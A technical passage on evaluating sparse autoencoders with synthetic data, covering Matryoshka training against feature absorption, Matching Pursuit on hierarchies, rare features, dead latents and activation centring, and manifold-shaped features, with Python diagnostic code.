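### How Matryoshka training counters absorption

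The loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the errors of its nested reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \text{other terms}$$

Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes. In the two-latent example, the sizes are 1 and 2. The first latent now has to reconstruct the data as well as possible by itself:

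| Solution | Error of the first latent alone | Error of both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed, parent latent first | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Absorbed, child latent first | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Correct, parent latent first | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Hedged, parent latent first | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.09 |

If the first latent is an absorbed parent latent, it does not fire when both features do, which happens in 12% of samples. The first reconstruction then misses the whole activation, for a squared error of 2. A correct parent latent misses only the child, so its squared error on those samples is 1. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty, but with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 the reduction is at most 0.02 over both reconstructions, too little to make up for the larger error.

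The advantage depends on how often the child fires when its parent does. If it did so more than half the time, an absorbed child latent in first place would have a lower error than a correct parent latent. A test of Matryoshka training should therefore include some children that nearly always fire with their parents.

The last row of the table shows the drawback. The first group is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Its parent latent can lower the error by pointing along P + 0.25C, which adds some of the child even when the child is absent. The second latent can only add to the reconstruction along its own direction, so it cannot remove this excess. This solution has a lower loss than the correct one, and the parent latent's cosine similarity with the parent falls to 0.97.

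*Feature hedging* points out that absorption adds a negative amount of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive amount. The paper therefore proposes weighting each group's error separately so that the two effects can balance. In the example, giving the first group a weight of 0.75 reduces the amount of the child in the parent latent from 0.25 to 0.22, but it also makes the nested loss less effective against absorption.

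With a multiplier of about 0.75 that compounds across the groups, the balanced version did better than the standard Matryoshka and a plain SAE on TPP, sparse probing and a measure of feature splitting. Chanin's audit showed that TPP is a poor metric, so the other two results are stronger evidence. Synthetic data would allow a more direct test, because the experimenter could measure hedging and absorption separately at each weight.

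### Matryoshka SAEs on a known hierarchy

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested the design on a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which some siblings are mutually exclusive. Both the standard and the Matryoshka SAE had 20 latents. The Matryoshka SAE used ten randomly chosen group sizes in each training batch and always included the full set of latents.

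In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, and parent and child directions were mixed. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents kept firing, and nearly every latent matched one true feature with small amounts of others mixed in, as expected from mild hedging.

The two SAEs may have differed in more than the nested loss. The paper lists automatic sparsity control, which targets the true L0 of 1.23, among the components specific to the Matryoshka SAE. If the standard SAE had no such control, it could have been sparser than the data, which encourages absorption. Matching the L0 of both SAEs would remove this doubt. The paper also shows the latents' activity on a single batch instead of reporting recall over many samples and seeds.

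The reduction in absorption carries over to a language model. On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%), and training it with five group sizes took about 50% longer.

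These results don't measure the hedging that Matryoshka training may introduce. The smallest group on Gemma had 2,048 latents, within the range where the earlier experiment on widening trained SAEs found the strongest signs of hedging. A first-letter latent could fire on all the right tokens and still have a decoder direction that mixes in features for some of the most common words.

### Does Matching Pursuit suit hierarchical data?

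*From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that Matching Pursuit suits hierarchies better, citing evidence that language models represent parent and child features in perpendicular directions, while siblings may overlap. After each pick, the remaining activation is perpendicular to the chosen latent, so picking the parent first should leave the child for a later pick.

The synthetic test had 20 features: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. It compared the similarities among the learned directions with those among the true ones, using one error score for pairs on the same level and another for pairs on different levels. When features on the same level overlapped little, the designs behaved as follows:

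- ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the similarities within levels but mixed parents into their children.
- Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative similarities that the true features didn't have.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs recovered both kinds of structure.

Matching Pursuit scored worse on both metrics as features on the same level became more similar. At the highest overlaps, it kept the levels separate but sacrificed the structure within them.

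The perpendicular remainder doesn't explain this success by itself, because it occurs with any set of decoder directions, including absorbed ones. Suppose the decoder contains P and a normalised P + C. When both features fire, the dot products are 1 and 1.41, so Matching Pursuit picks the combined latent and leaves no remainder. With one pick, the absorbed decoder reconstructs the input perfectly and the correct one doesn't, while with two picks both do. A $k$ that is too low therefore favours absorption in Matching Pursuit, as it does in BatchTopK, and Matching Pursuit's success on the small tree must depend partly on the training process or on the chosen sparsity.

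Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtained a very different result on a larger hierarchy. On the deep version of SynthSAEBench, with six levels below the root and an L0 of 25 for every SAE, Matryoshka had the highest MCC and F1. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but did poorly on both measures of feature recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were in between.

This is strong evidence against using Matching Pursuit simply because the data are hierarchical. It doesn't show that hierarchy caused the failure, because the two tests also differ in other ways:

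| | *From Flat to Hierarchical* | Deep version of SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 20 | 16,384 |
| Levels below the top | 1 | 6 |
| Latents | Not the variable under test | 4,096, a quarter of the features |
| Overlap | Set by the experimenter within each level | Random, across all features |
| Main scores | Errors in the similarities between directions | MCC and F1 |
| Best design | Matching Pursuit | Matryoshka |

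Overlap is the most likely reason for the reversal. In the earlier sweep over dimensions, which used the original, shallower trees, Matching Pursuit recovered features less well as they became more crowded. To check this, one could train the same designs on a small deep tree with perpendicular features and a latent for each feature, then add overlap, then remove latents. If Matching Pursuit fails only after overlap is added, depth is not the problem.

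Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench may also depend on its group sizes, which were 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. Both versions of the benchmark have 128 roots, so the smallest group could hold exactly one latent per tree. This match may be an accident, but nobody would know the right sizes for a language model. Testing group sizes of 100 or 200, or random ones, would show whether the lead depends on the match. It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from handling hierarchy, because none of the published ablations removes the trees altogether.

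### Separating parent gating from mutual exclusion

SynthSAEBench combines parent gating with mutual exclusion, and the two can have different effects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define them separately but do not test one without the other.

In the earlier example, "dog" fires in 20% of samples and each of four breeds fires in 4%. With gating alone, each breed fires in 20% of the dog samples, independently of the other breeds. If the breeds are also mutually exclusive, a second breed never fires in samples that contain the first, but it fires in 25% of the dog samples that don't, so the breeds are negatively correlated.

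Exclusion should also make full absorption easier. If every breed latent contains the whole dog direction, the SAE can reconstruct any single breed without the dog latent. It then needs the dog latent only for the 20% of dog samples without a breed, so that latent's recall falls to 0.2. The family's L0 falls from 0.36 to 0.20, and the reconstruction stays perfect.

Without exclusion, at least two breeds fire together in 18% of the dog samples. If each breed latent contained the full dog direction, the reconstruction would include that direction more than once. An L1 SAE can avoid this error by absorbing less. If each breed latent contains a quarter of the dog direction, the dog latent can output 0.75 with one breed, 0.5 with two and so on, and every reconstruction remains perfect. Gating alone should therefore tend to weaken the dog latent, while adding exclusion allows it to be turned off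 without losing accuracy. This prediction comes from the arithmetic and still needs to be tested experimentally.

In Matryoshka SAEs, mutual exclusion can also produce negative cosine similarities between sibling latents. Suppose the dog latent hedges and contains 0.1 of each breed's direction. When "poodle" fires, the dog latent adds 0.1 of the poodle direction and 0.1 of each of the other three, which are always absent. The poodle latent can cancel these by including −0.1 of each. If all four breed latents do the same, each pair has a cosine similarity of about −0.19, although the true directions are perpendicular. This could explain the negative similarities between siblings in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, if the siblings there excluded one another.

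Four data sets with the same measured firing rates would separate these effects:

1. Independent features show the errors that occur without either rule.
2. Exclusion without a parent should do little at these rates. A breed's rate changes only from 4.2% when another breed is absent to zero when it is present.
3. Gating without exclusion should produce partial absorption in L1 SAEs.
4. Gating with exclusion should allow full absorption, and negative sibling similarities in Matryoshka SAEs.

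The parent must sometimes fire without any of its children, but in the standard SynthSAEBench model this often doesn't happen. An SAE could then drop the parent latent and still reconstruct the family perfectly from four latents, each combining the parent with one child. Parent scaling makes the parent and its children even harder to separate. A test of absorption should lower the children's firing rates and leave parent scaling off at first.

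### Parent-child diagnostics

The most direct test for absorption compares the parent latent's recall when a child is present with its recall when all the children are absent. The ratio of its average outputs in the two cases detects partial absorption, which recall misses. The code below computes both, along with the similarities between the family's decoder directions:

```python
import torch

def check_family(decoder, latents, fires, directions, parent, children):
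    w = torch.nn.functional.normalize(decoder, dim=1)
    best = (w @ directions.T).argmax(dim=0)   # closest latent to each feature
    p = best[parent].item()
    alone = fires[:, parent] & ~fires[:, children].any(dim=1)
    ref = latents[alone, p]
    rows = []
    for child in children:
        out = latents[fires[:, parent] & fires[:, child], p]
        rows.append({
            "recall, child absent": (ref > 0).float().mean().item(),
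            "recall, child present": (out > 0).float().mean().item(),
            "strength ratio": (out.mean() / ref.mean()).item(),
            "parent-child similarity": (w[p] @ w[best[child]]).item(),
        })
    c = w[best[children]]
    return rows, c @ c.T                      # similarities between siblings
```

The inputs `latents` and `fires` have one row per sample, and `fires` contains the true firings after gating and exclusion. If the parent and a child have the same closest latent, their similarity is 1 and the SAE has no separate latent for one of them.

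For the dog family, with perpendicular directions and constant strengths, the expected values are:

| Solution | Recall, breed absent | Recall, breed present | Strength ratio | Dog and breed latents | Two breed latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full absorption, with exclusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Absorption of a quarter, without exclusion | 1 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
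| Hedging in the dog latent, with exclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.19 |

The strength ratio in the third row is below 0.75 because other breeds are sometimes present too. In the last row, the ratio would rise above 1 if the dog latent's encoder also contained some of the breeds.

Comparing each latent with the true features shows whether absorption or hedging occurred. Under absorption, the child's latent contains some of the parent feature, while under hedging, the parent's latent contains some of the child feature. Either error can make the two latents positively similar, so that similarity alone doesn't distinguish them. If the true features overlap, the similarity between them is the baseline for these comparisons.

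## Testing rare features, varying strengths and constant offsets

An SAE trained on squared error gains little by learning a feature that fires rarely or weakly. Suppose it leaves out a feature with firing rate $p$ and strength $\mu$, and its decoder bias supplies the feature's average. If the feature overlaps with no other, the mean squared error rises by

$$p(1-p)\mu^2$$

For a feature of strength 5 that fires in 40% of samples, the increase is 0.4 × 0.6 × 25 = 6. If the same feature fired in 0.05% of samples, the increase would be 0.0125, or 480 times smaller. Without a bias, the two increases are 10 and 0.0125. The rates of 40% and 0.05% are the highest and lowest in SynthSAEBench-16k, where the rarest feature also has a strength of only 4, so its increase is 0.008.

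Whether this small loss leads to a missing feature depends on what limits the SAE:

- With too few latents, and one feature per latent, the error is lowest when the latents go to the features with the largest $p(1-p)\mu^2$. Rare and weak features both lose out.
- With too low an L0, the SAE has to leave out some of the features that are active in a sample. Leaving out one of strength $c$ adds $c^2$ to that sample's error, however rare the feature is. Only weakness counts against it.
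- With an L1 penalty, a latent that outputs $f$ for a feature of strength $c$ contributes $(c-f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss, which is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ is best left out. The firing rate multiplies both terms, so it makes no difference.

Omitting a rare feature therefore doesn't lower the loss of an SAE with enough latents, the right L0 and a small penalty, but the SAE may still fail to learn the feature in training. With batches of 1,024 samples, the most common feature of SynthSAEBench-16k appears about 410 times per batch, while the rarest appears about once every two batches.

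### Weak features next to strong ones

A test of strength should give all features the same firing rate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) ran such a test on GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. One of the model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) encodes both the name that completes the sentence and the name that the sentence repeats. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the names in the first role but no more than 10% of the names in the second, even though the directions for the first role were only moderately longer. After noticing this gap, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing share of the first-role directions from the activations, and the SAEs found more of the names in the second role.

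To check whether strength alone could cause this, they made each artificial activation by adding a randomly chosen strong vector to a randomly chosen weak one. The vectors were random, with average lengths matching those in GPT-2. With 216 names in each role, every vector appeared in about 0.5% of samples. The L1 SAEs easily learned a latent with an F1 of at least 0.9 for each strong vector, but less often for the weak ones.

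Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion, a name that overstates the result somewhat. The gap narrowed and eventually disappeared as they lowered the F1 threshold. The SAEs did have latents for the weak features, but those latents made more detection errors. Either interference from the strong vectors or the L1 penalty, which suppresses weak outputs, could explain the errors. Repeating the test with TopK SAEs would separate these explanations.

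### Changing the rates and the spread of strengths

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs kept the best MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction, in the earlier sweep that scaled all of SynthSAEBench's firing rates together. This sweep changes how many features are active, but the most common feature still fires 800 times as often as the rarest, so the results reveal little about how SAEs handle rare features in particular.

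*Beyond SAEs* has a better design for that purpose. It ranks the features in random order and sets their rates to

$$p_i = \min(1, C r_i^{-\beta})$$

where $r_i$ is the rank and the constant $C$ keeps the expected number of active features at 60. Raising $\beta$ makes common features more common and rare ones rarer, while the directions and the average strength stay the same. If $\beta$ is so large that some rates reach the limit of 1, the true L0 drops below 60, so the experimenter should measure it.

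To test varying strengths, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same standard deviation of firing strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10. Explained variance and F1 fell for every SAE at high standard deviations, but MCC rose. They suggest that very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to tell from interference. By a rough calculation, at a standard deviation of 10 about one firing in nine has a strength below 2, which is about the size of the interference from the other active features.

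The plain L1 SAE had the highest MCC of all designs at high spread, although it has the lowest on the standard benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why.

The sweep itself may be part of the answer. At the widest spread, ReLU turns about a third of all firings into zeros, so the true L0 should also fall by about a third. The SAEs' L0 stayed at 25, which was probably too high at that spread. An L1 SAE is penalized for every unit of output, so it may keep its surplus activations small, while a BatchTopK SAE can use them freely to reduce the error. This is only a guess, but lowering the SAEs' L0 along with the true L0 would test it.

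The zeros may also affect F1 directly. The written definition counts a feature as firing whenever its threshold is passed, even if its strength is then zero. Taken literally, this definition would limit even a perfect detector to a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.8. Counting only strengths above zero avoids the problem.

With log-normal strengths, as in *Beyond SAEs*, the experimenter can vary the spread without removing any firings. Holding the mean squared strength fixed also keeps each feature's weight in the loss constant. If the standard deviation is $v$ times the mean, this requires dividing the mean by $\sqrt{1+v^2}$.

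### Dead latents on SynthSAEBench

A latent that stops firing gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can stay dead even if some features have no latent. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, which asks the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones have missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = s \, \| (a - \hat{a}) - \hat{e} \|_2^2, \qquad s = \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{dead}}}{k_{\text{aux}}}, 1\right)$$

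Here $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_{\text{aux}}$ most active dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to half the number of dimensions, which is 384 for the standard benchmark. The factor $s$ weakens the loss when few latents are dead.

BatchTopK SAEs still had dead latents at an L0 of 15, and Matryoshka SAEs had many more. L1 SAEs avoided dead latents when the penalty increased gradually during training, and JumpReLU SAEs had few after some tuning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop in Matryoshka scores at low L0 to dead latents, not to the nested design itself.

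The benchmark's firing rates may explain why a low L0 hurts Matryoshka SAEs most. The 128 tree roots together contribute about eight active features per sample and their children about eight more, which already exceeds an L0 of 15. An active latent in the first group also reduces the error of all four nested reconstructions, while one in the last group improves only the full reconstruction. Training therefore favours the early latents and leaves few activations for the thousands of later ones. Counting the dead latents in each group would test this explanation.

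Early latents can die too, and the standard auxiliary loss gives them a poor target. Suppose a latent among the first 128 is dead and no other latent in that group represents the "dog" feature. If later latents reconstruct "dog" well, the full SAE's error contains almost none of it, so the auxiliary loss barely trains the dead latent to represent it. The error of the first 128 latents alone would be a better target because it still contains the whole feature.

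Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each group, in which the dead latents of that group reconstruct $a - \hat{a}_m$, the error of the first $m$ latents. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the SAEs, especially at low L0, but did not eliminate the problem. The benefit may be limited because the first group has only 128 latents, so its factor $s$ cannot exceed one third when $k_{\text{aux}}$ is 384.

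The number of dead latents depends on L0 in the same way when SAEs are trained on real activations. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) for medical search. The share of dead latents fell from 29% with $k = 64$ to 4% with $k = 256$. With $k = 64$, adding an auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38.

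The same auxiliary loss can hide differences between designs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with one whose encoder scores latents by cosine similarity. In the main runs on the language model Qwen3-8B, which used the loss, both had almost no dead latents. Without it, the standard SAE had 61%, 83% and 78% dead latents at three layers, and the best cosine version had 41%, 72% and 28%. Running the comparison both with and without the loss is therefore useful for studying why latents die.

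Reviving dead latents is useful only if they then learn features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tested this with 16,384 known features and the same number of latents. It modified several standard designs, for example by resampling, which resets dead latents so they can learn something new. The changes improved recovery even among the rarest fifth of features, although the paper's own method did better in all five rarity groups. The modified designs also had different learning rates and sparsity targets, so the gain may not come from resampling.

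### A constant offset can kill latents before training

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* tests a different cause, which has nothing to do with the features. It adds a constant offset to one dimension of its synthetic data (100 features in 50 dimensions) and measures the offset's severity by the ratio mentioned earlier:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

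where $\mu$ is now the mean activation and $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. Before training, the biases are zero, and a latent with encoder direction $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

A constant offset adds the same amount to a latent's weighted sum for every sample. If one dimension always has a value near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a weight of 0.01 on that dimension adds about 10 to the sum, so the latent always fires. With a weight of −0.01, the latent never fires.

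For random encoder directions, the study derives the share of latents that are negative on all of $N$ samples:

$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$$

With 100,000 samples, $C$ is 4.26. In a TopK SAE with $n$ latents, a latent must also be among the $k$ largest at least once. The share that never is comes to about $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. With 100 latents and $k$ at 5, the formulas give:

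| Severity $\gamma$ | Always negative | Never among the five largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 79% |
| 10 | 34% | 89% |
| 20 | 42% | 92% |
| 50 | 47% | 94% |

In the experiments, the number of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$. The first formula matched the observed rates closely, and the second did so once $\gamma$ exceeded about 3.

Training can repair the damage, but slowly. At a $\gamma$ of 20, latents that were positive but too small revived within about 200,000 steps. The latents that fire on every sample first learn to reconstruct the offset, and then their outputs shrink, which lets other latents fire. Latents that are always negative can revive only if the bias learns the offset and subtracts it, and they never revived when the experimenters froze the bias. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

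The bias learns slowly because its gradient does not grow with the offset, while the gradients of the encoder weights do. The live latents therefore learn the offset first, leaving little error to train the bias. The bias reached 99% of the offset within 120,000 steps when all weights were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

An auxiliary loss can't solve this, because it usually applies ReLU to the dead latents, and negative latents then get no gradient. When the problem is moderate, the loss helps by keeping other latents from turning negative during training. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces that ReLU with a leaky version, which gives negative latents a small gradient. A synthetic check confirmed that the gradients were no longer zero, but did not confirm that the latents went on to learn features.

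Setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training removes the constant part from the start. At $\gamma = 40$, this left almost no dead latents and raised the average similarity between a feature and its nearest latent from 0.38 to 0.97. One hundred random latents in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the SAE without centring had learned almost nothing about the features.

This mechanism does not explain the dead latents on SynthSAEBench. By a rough calculation, $\gamma$ is below 0.5 there, even if the bias has a length of 10.

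### Did centring work on real models?

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation with death rates before training of 0.82 for latents that are always negative and 0.89 for those that never reach the top $k$. Centring lowered the share of dead latents at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, which predicts molecular structures. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred SAE with four times as many latents (73).

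Centring changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low. SAEs could be trained without dead latents on all the language models in the study's main comparison, so offsets seem to matter mainly for biological and vision models.

In some models, a few tokens have extremely long activations that distort the mean, a property the synthetic data lacked. On one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%. Centring on the geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values, reduced it to zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore uses the geometric median by default.

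Centring failed on Evo1, a genome model, because of the other property. Only 4 of its 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) contain 99% of the variance. Latents that point elsewhere have small outputs and never reach the top $k$. Even with centring, 73% of latents were dead before training and about 58% were dead after it. Rescaling all principal components to the same variance reduced the share dead before training to zero.

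Severity alone also doesn't determine how quickly latents recover. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead latents, but AlphaFold3's offset was 160 times longer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. A synthetic test should therefore vary the length of the offset as well as $\gamma$, by scaling the features and the offset together.

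### Plotting recovery against rate and strength

A plot of recovery against firing rate alone can mislead if rare features are also weaker, as they are in SynthSAEBench. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) avoids this by varying firing rate and strength independently. It divides 1,024 features into four groups, crossing firing rates of 0.02 and 0.20 with high and low strength, and reports the share recovered in each. Its results are complicated by drawing strengths from a normal distribution centred on zero. Half the strengths are therefore negative, and an SAE with non-negative latents needs two opposite latents to represent each feature fully.

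The code below uses positive strengths and a finer grid, with 32 firing rates from 0.0005 to 0.1 and 32 average strengths from 0.32 to 3.2. The true L0 is about 20.

```python
import torch

side, dim = 32, 256
rates = torch.logspace(-3.3, -1, side).repeat_interleave(side)
means = torch.logspace(-0.5, 0.5, side).repeat(side)
directions = torch.nn.functional.normalize(
    torch.randn(side * side, dim), dim=1)

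def sample(batch, spread=0.2):
    fires = torch.rand(batch, side * side) < rates
    noise = torch.exp(spread * torch.randn(batch, side * side)
                      - spread**2 / 2)         # averages 1
    return (fires * means * noise) @ directions, fires

def recovery_map(decoder, bins=4, threshold=0.8):  # one direction per row
    w = torch.nn.functional.normalize(decoder, dim=1)
    best = (directions @ w.T).amax(dim=1)      # nearest latent
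    size = side // bins
    found = (best > threshold).float()
    return found.reshape(bins, size, bins, size).mean(dim=(1, 3))
```

The result is a table with firing rates as rows and strengths as columns, in which each cell gives the share recovered among 64 features. It is best drawn as a heat map with logarithmic axes and with lines of equal $p(1-p)\mu^2$ on top. The shape of the boundary between recovered and missed features points to a cause:

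| Where recovery drops | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Along a line of equal $p(1-p)\mu^2$ | Too few latents | Add latents |
| Below a certain firing rate, at any strength | Too few training examples | Train on more samples |
| Below a certain strength, at any rate | Low L0, L1 penalty or interference | Raise the L0, lower the penalty or add dimensions |

A second map should show F1, because a latent can have the right direction and still miss weak firings. The experimenter should choose the best latent for each feature on half the samples and score it on the other half, since picking the best of many latents on the same data inflates the scores of rare features. Each cell also needs its own baseline, such as the F1 of a latent that always fires. With 500,000 samples, the rarest features fire about 250 times each, enough to measure recall near 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03.

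## Testing features that are curves or surfaces

A single direction works well for a property that varies in degree, but not for one that runs in a cycle. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, but placing the days along a line from Monday to Sunday would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so each day's position on it has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the day's angle around the circle.

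Two coordinates could also just be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation of its axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent, and dog breeds are reducible because they never occur together. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates always occur together and each restricts the other. For example, when cos θ is 1, sin θ must be 0.

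The weekdays may not form a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B represents anything between neighbouring days. Adding a time of day to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. In that case, an SAE with one latent per day could be correct, but it would count as a failure under a score designed for a continuous ring. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses whether the feature is continuous or a set of separate states.

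### Why one-to-one matching fails

MCC needs a list of true directions, and a circle doesn't supply one. Suppose the experimenter enters the horizontal and vertical axes of the plane as two true directions, and compares two SAEs:

- The first has four latents, at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Together they can reconstruct every point on the circle. Each has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.71 with its nearest axis, so the MCC is 0.71.
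- The second has seven latents spaced evenly around the circle, starting at the horizontal axis, and each fires only on its own arc. The two best matches have similarities of 1 and 0.97, so the MCC is 0.99. The other five latents don't count.

MCC scores the SAE that cuts the circle into seven pieces higher because one piece happens to line up with an arbitrary axis. Rotating the axes by 45° would give the first SAE a perfect score without changing either SAE.

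The first SAE needs more than two latents because latents cannot be negative. Two perpendicular latents reach only a quarter of the plane. Three can cover the whole plane if they are spread widely enough, but the simplest solution is four latents in two opposite pairs.

### A benchmark with 48 known shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, built synthetic data from eight types of shape. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.)

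| Shape | Coordinates needed to locate a point on it | Dimensions it occupies |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 |
| Torus | 2 | 4 |

Each type has six variants, which makes 48 shapes. Every shape gets its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. A sample is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

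Bhalla and colleagues centre every shape on the origin and rescale it to the same average squared length, so that large shapes don't dominate the loss. The variants of circles, spheres, disks and segments differed only in size, so after rescaling, each of these types consists of six copies of the same shape in different subspaces.

The 48 shapes occupy 6 × 21 = 126 dimensions in total, slightly fewer than the 128 available. By the paper's definition, superposition occurs when features need more dimensions than are available, so the benchmark has none, although its random subspaces still overlap somewhat. The benchmark mainly tests shape, and a test of crowding would need more shapes or fewer available dimensions.

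An SAE captures a shape if one small group of latents, $G$, reconstructs the shape's contribution to every sample. For every point $m$ on the shape,

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i \in G} f_i w_i \Big\| \leq \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is a latent's output, $w_i$ its decoder direction and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. The group may contain no more latents than the shape has dimensions, so a circle gets two. To measure capture, Bhalla and colleagues take the samples that contain the shape, switch off all latents outside the group, and compute the share of the shape's variance that remains explained:

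$$R^2_G = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat{m}_G\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{m}_G$ is the group's reconstruction and $\bar{m}$ is the shape's mean. They distinguish three regimes:

- In capture, a few latents represent the whole shape together.
- In shattering, many latents each cover their own patch and rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping patches, and several fire at every point.

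Two further measures help tell these apart. Support size counts the latents that fire on at least 10% of a shape's points. Receptive field spread is the average distance between the points where a latent fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole shape. It is near 0 for a latent that covers a small patch and near 1 for a latent that fires everywhere.

### Capture depends on sparsity

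Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at nine values of $k$ between 3 and 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best at an intermediate $k$. The shapes shattered at lower values and became diluted at higher ones.

The best value of $k$ is less clear. The $R^2$ score peaked near $k = 4$, with only one lower setting tested, while the groups of latents for different shapes separated most cleanly between 8 and 16. The second range is easier to explain, because the average shape occupies 2.6 dimensions and four shapes therefore need about 10.5 active latents. At $k = 4$ there is only one active latent per shape, so the autoencoder can reconstruct a circle only by cutting it into pieces.

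The way the groups are chosen may distort the $R^2$ score. The published procedure repeatedly picks the decoder direction that explains the most remaining variance of the shape, then removes everything along that direction. Once it has picked a latent that points right, no variance remains on that axis, so the latent that points left explains none of the remaining variance. An SAE with two pairs of opposite latents reconstructs a circle perfectly, but the first two latents picked would score 0.5 and further picks might add nothing. Choosing latents by how much they improve the reconstruction avoids this.

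Support size can also miss latents that each cover a small part of a feature. If 20 latents each cover a twentieth of a circle, none fires on 10% of the points, so the support size is zero. Lowering the threshold to 1% would count them.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the groups needed many more latents than a shape has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as dilution, but the selection procedure could account for part of the excess.

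### Recovering a shape from a group of latents

Even when an SAE has split a shape among many latents, the latents may still contain it collectively. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups without using the ground truth. They record only whether each latent fires ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

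The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents fire together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if less often. A standard clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign. On the synthetic data, these groups matched the true shapes, and reconstructions from a single group had the right form even outside the capture regime.

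Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle using similarity between decoder directions, but this method can miss such groups because two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, just like two latents for unrelated features.

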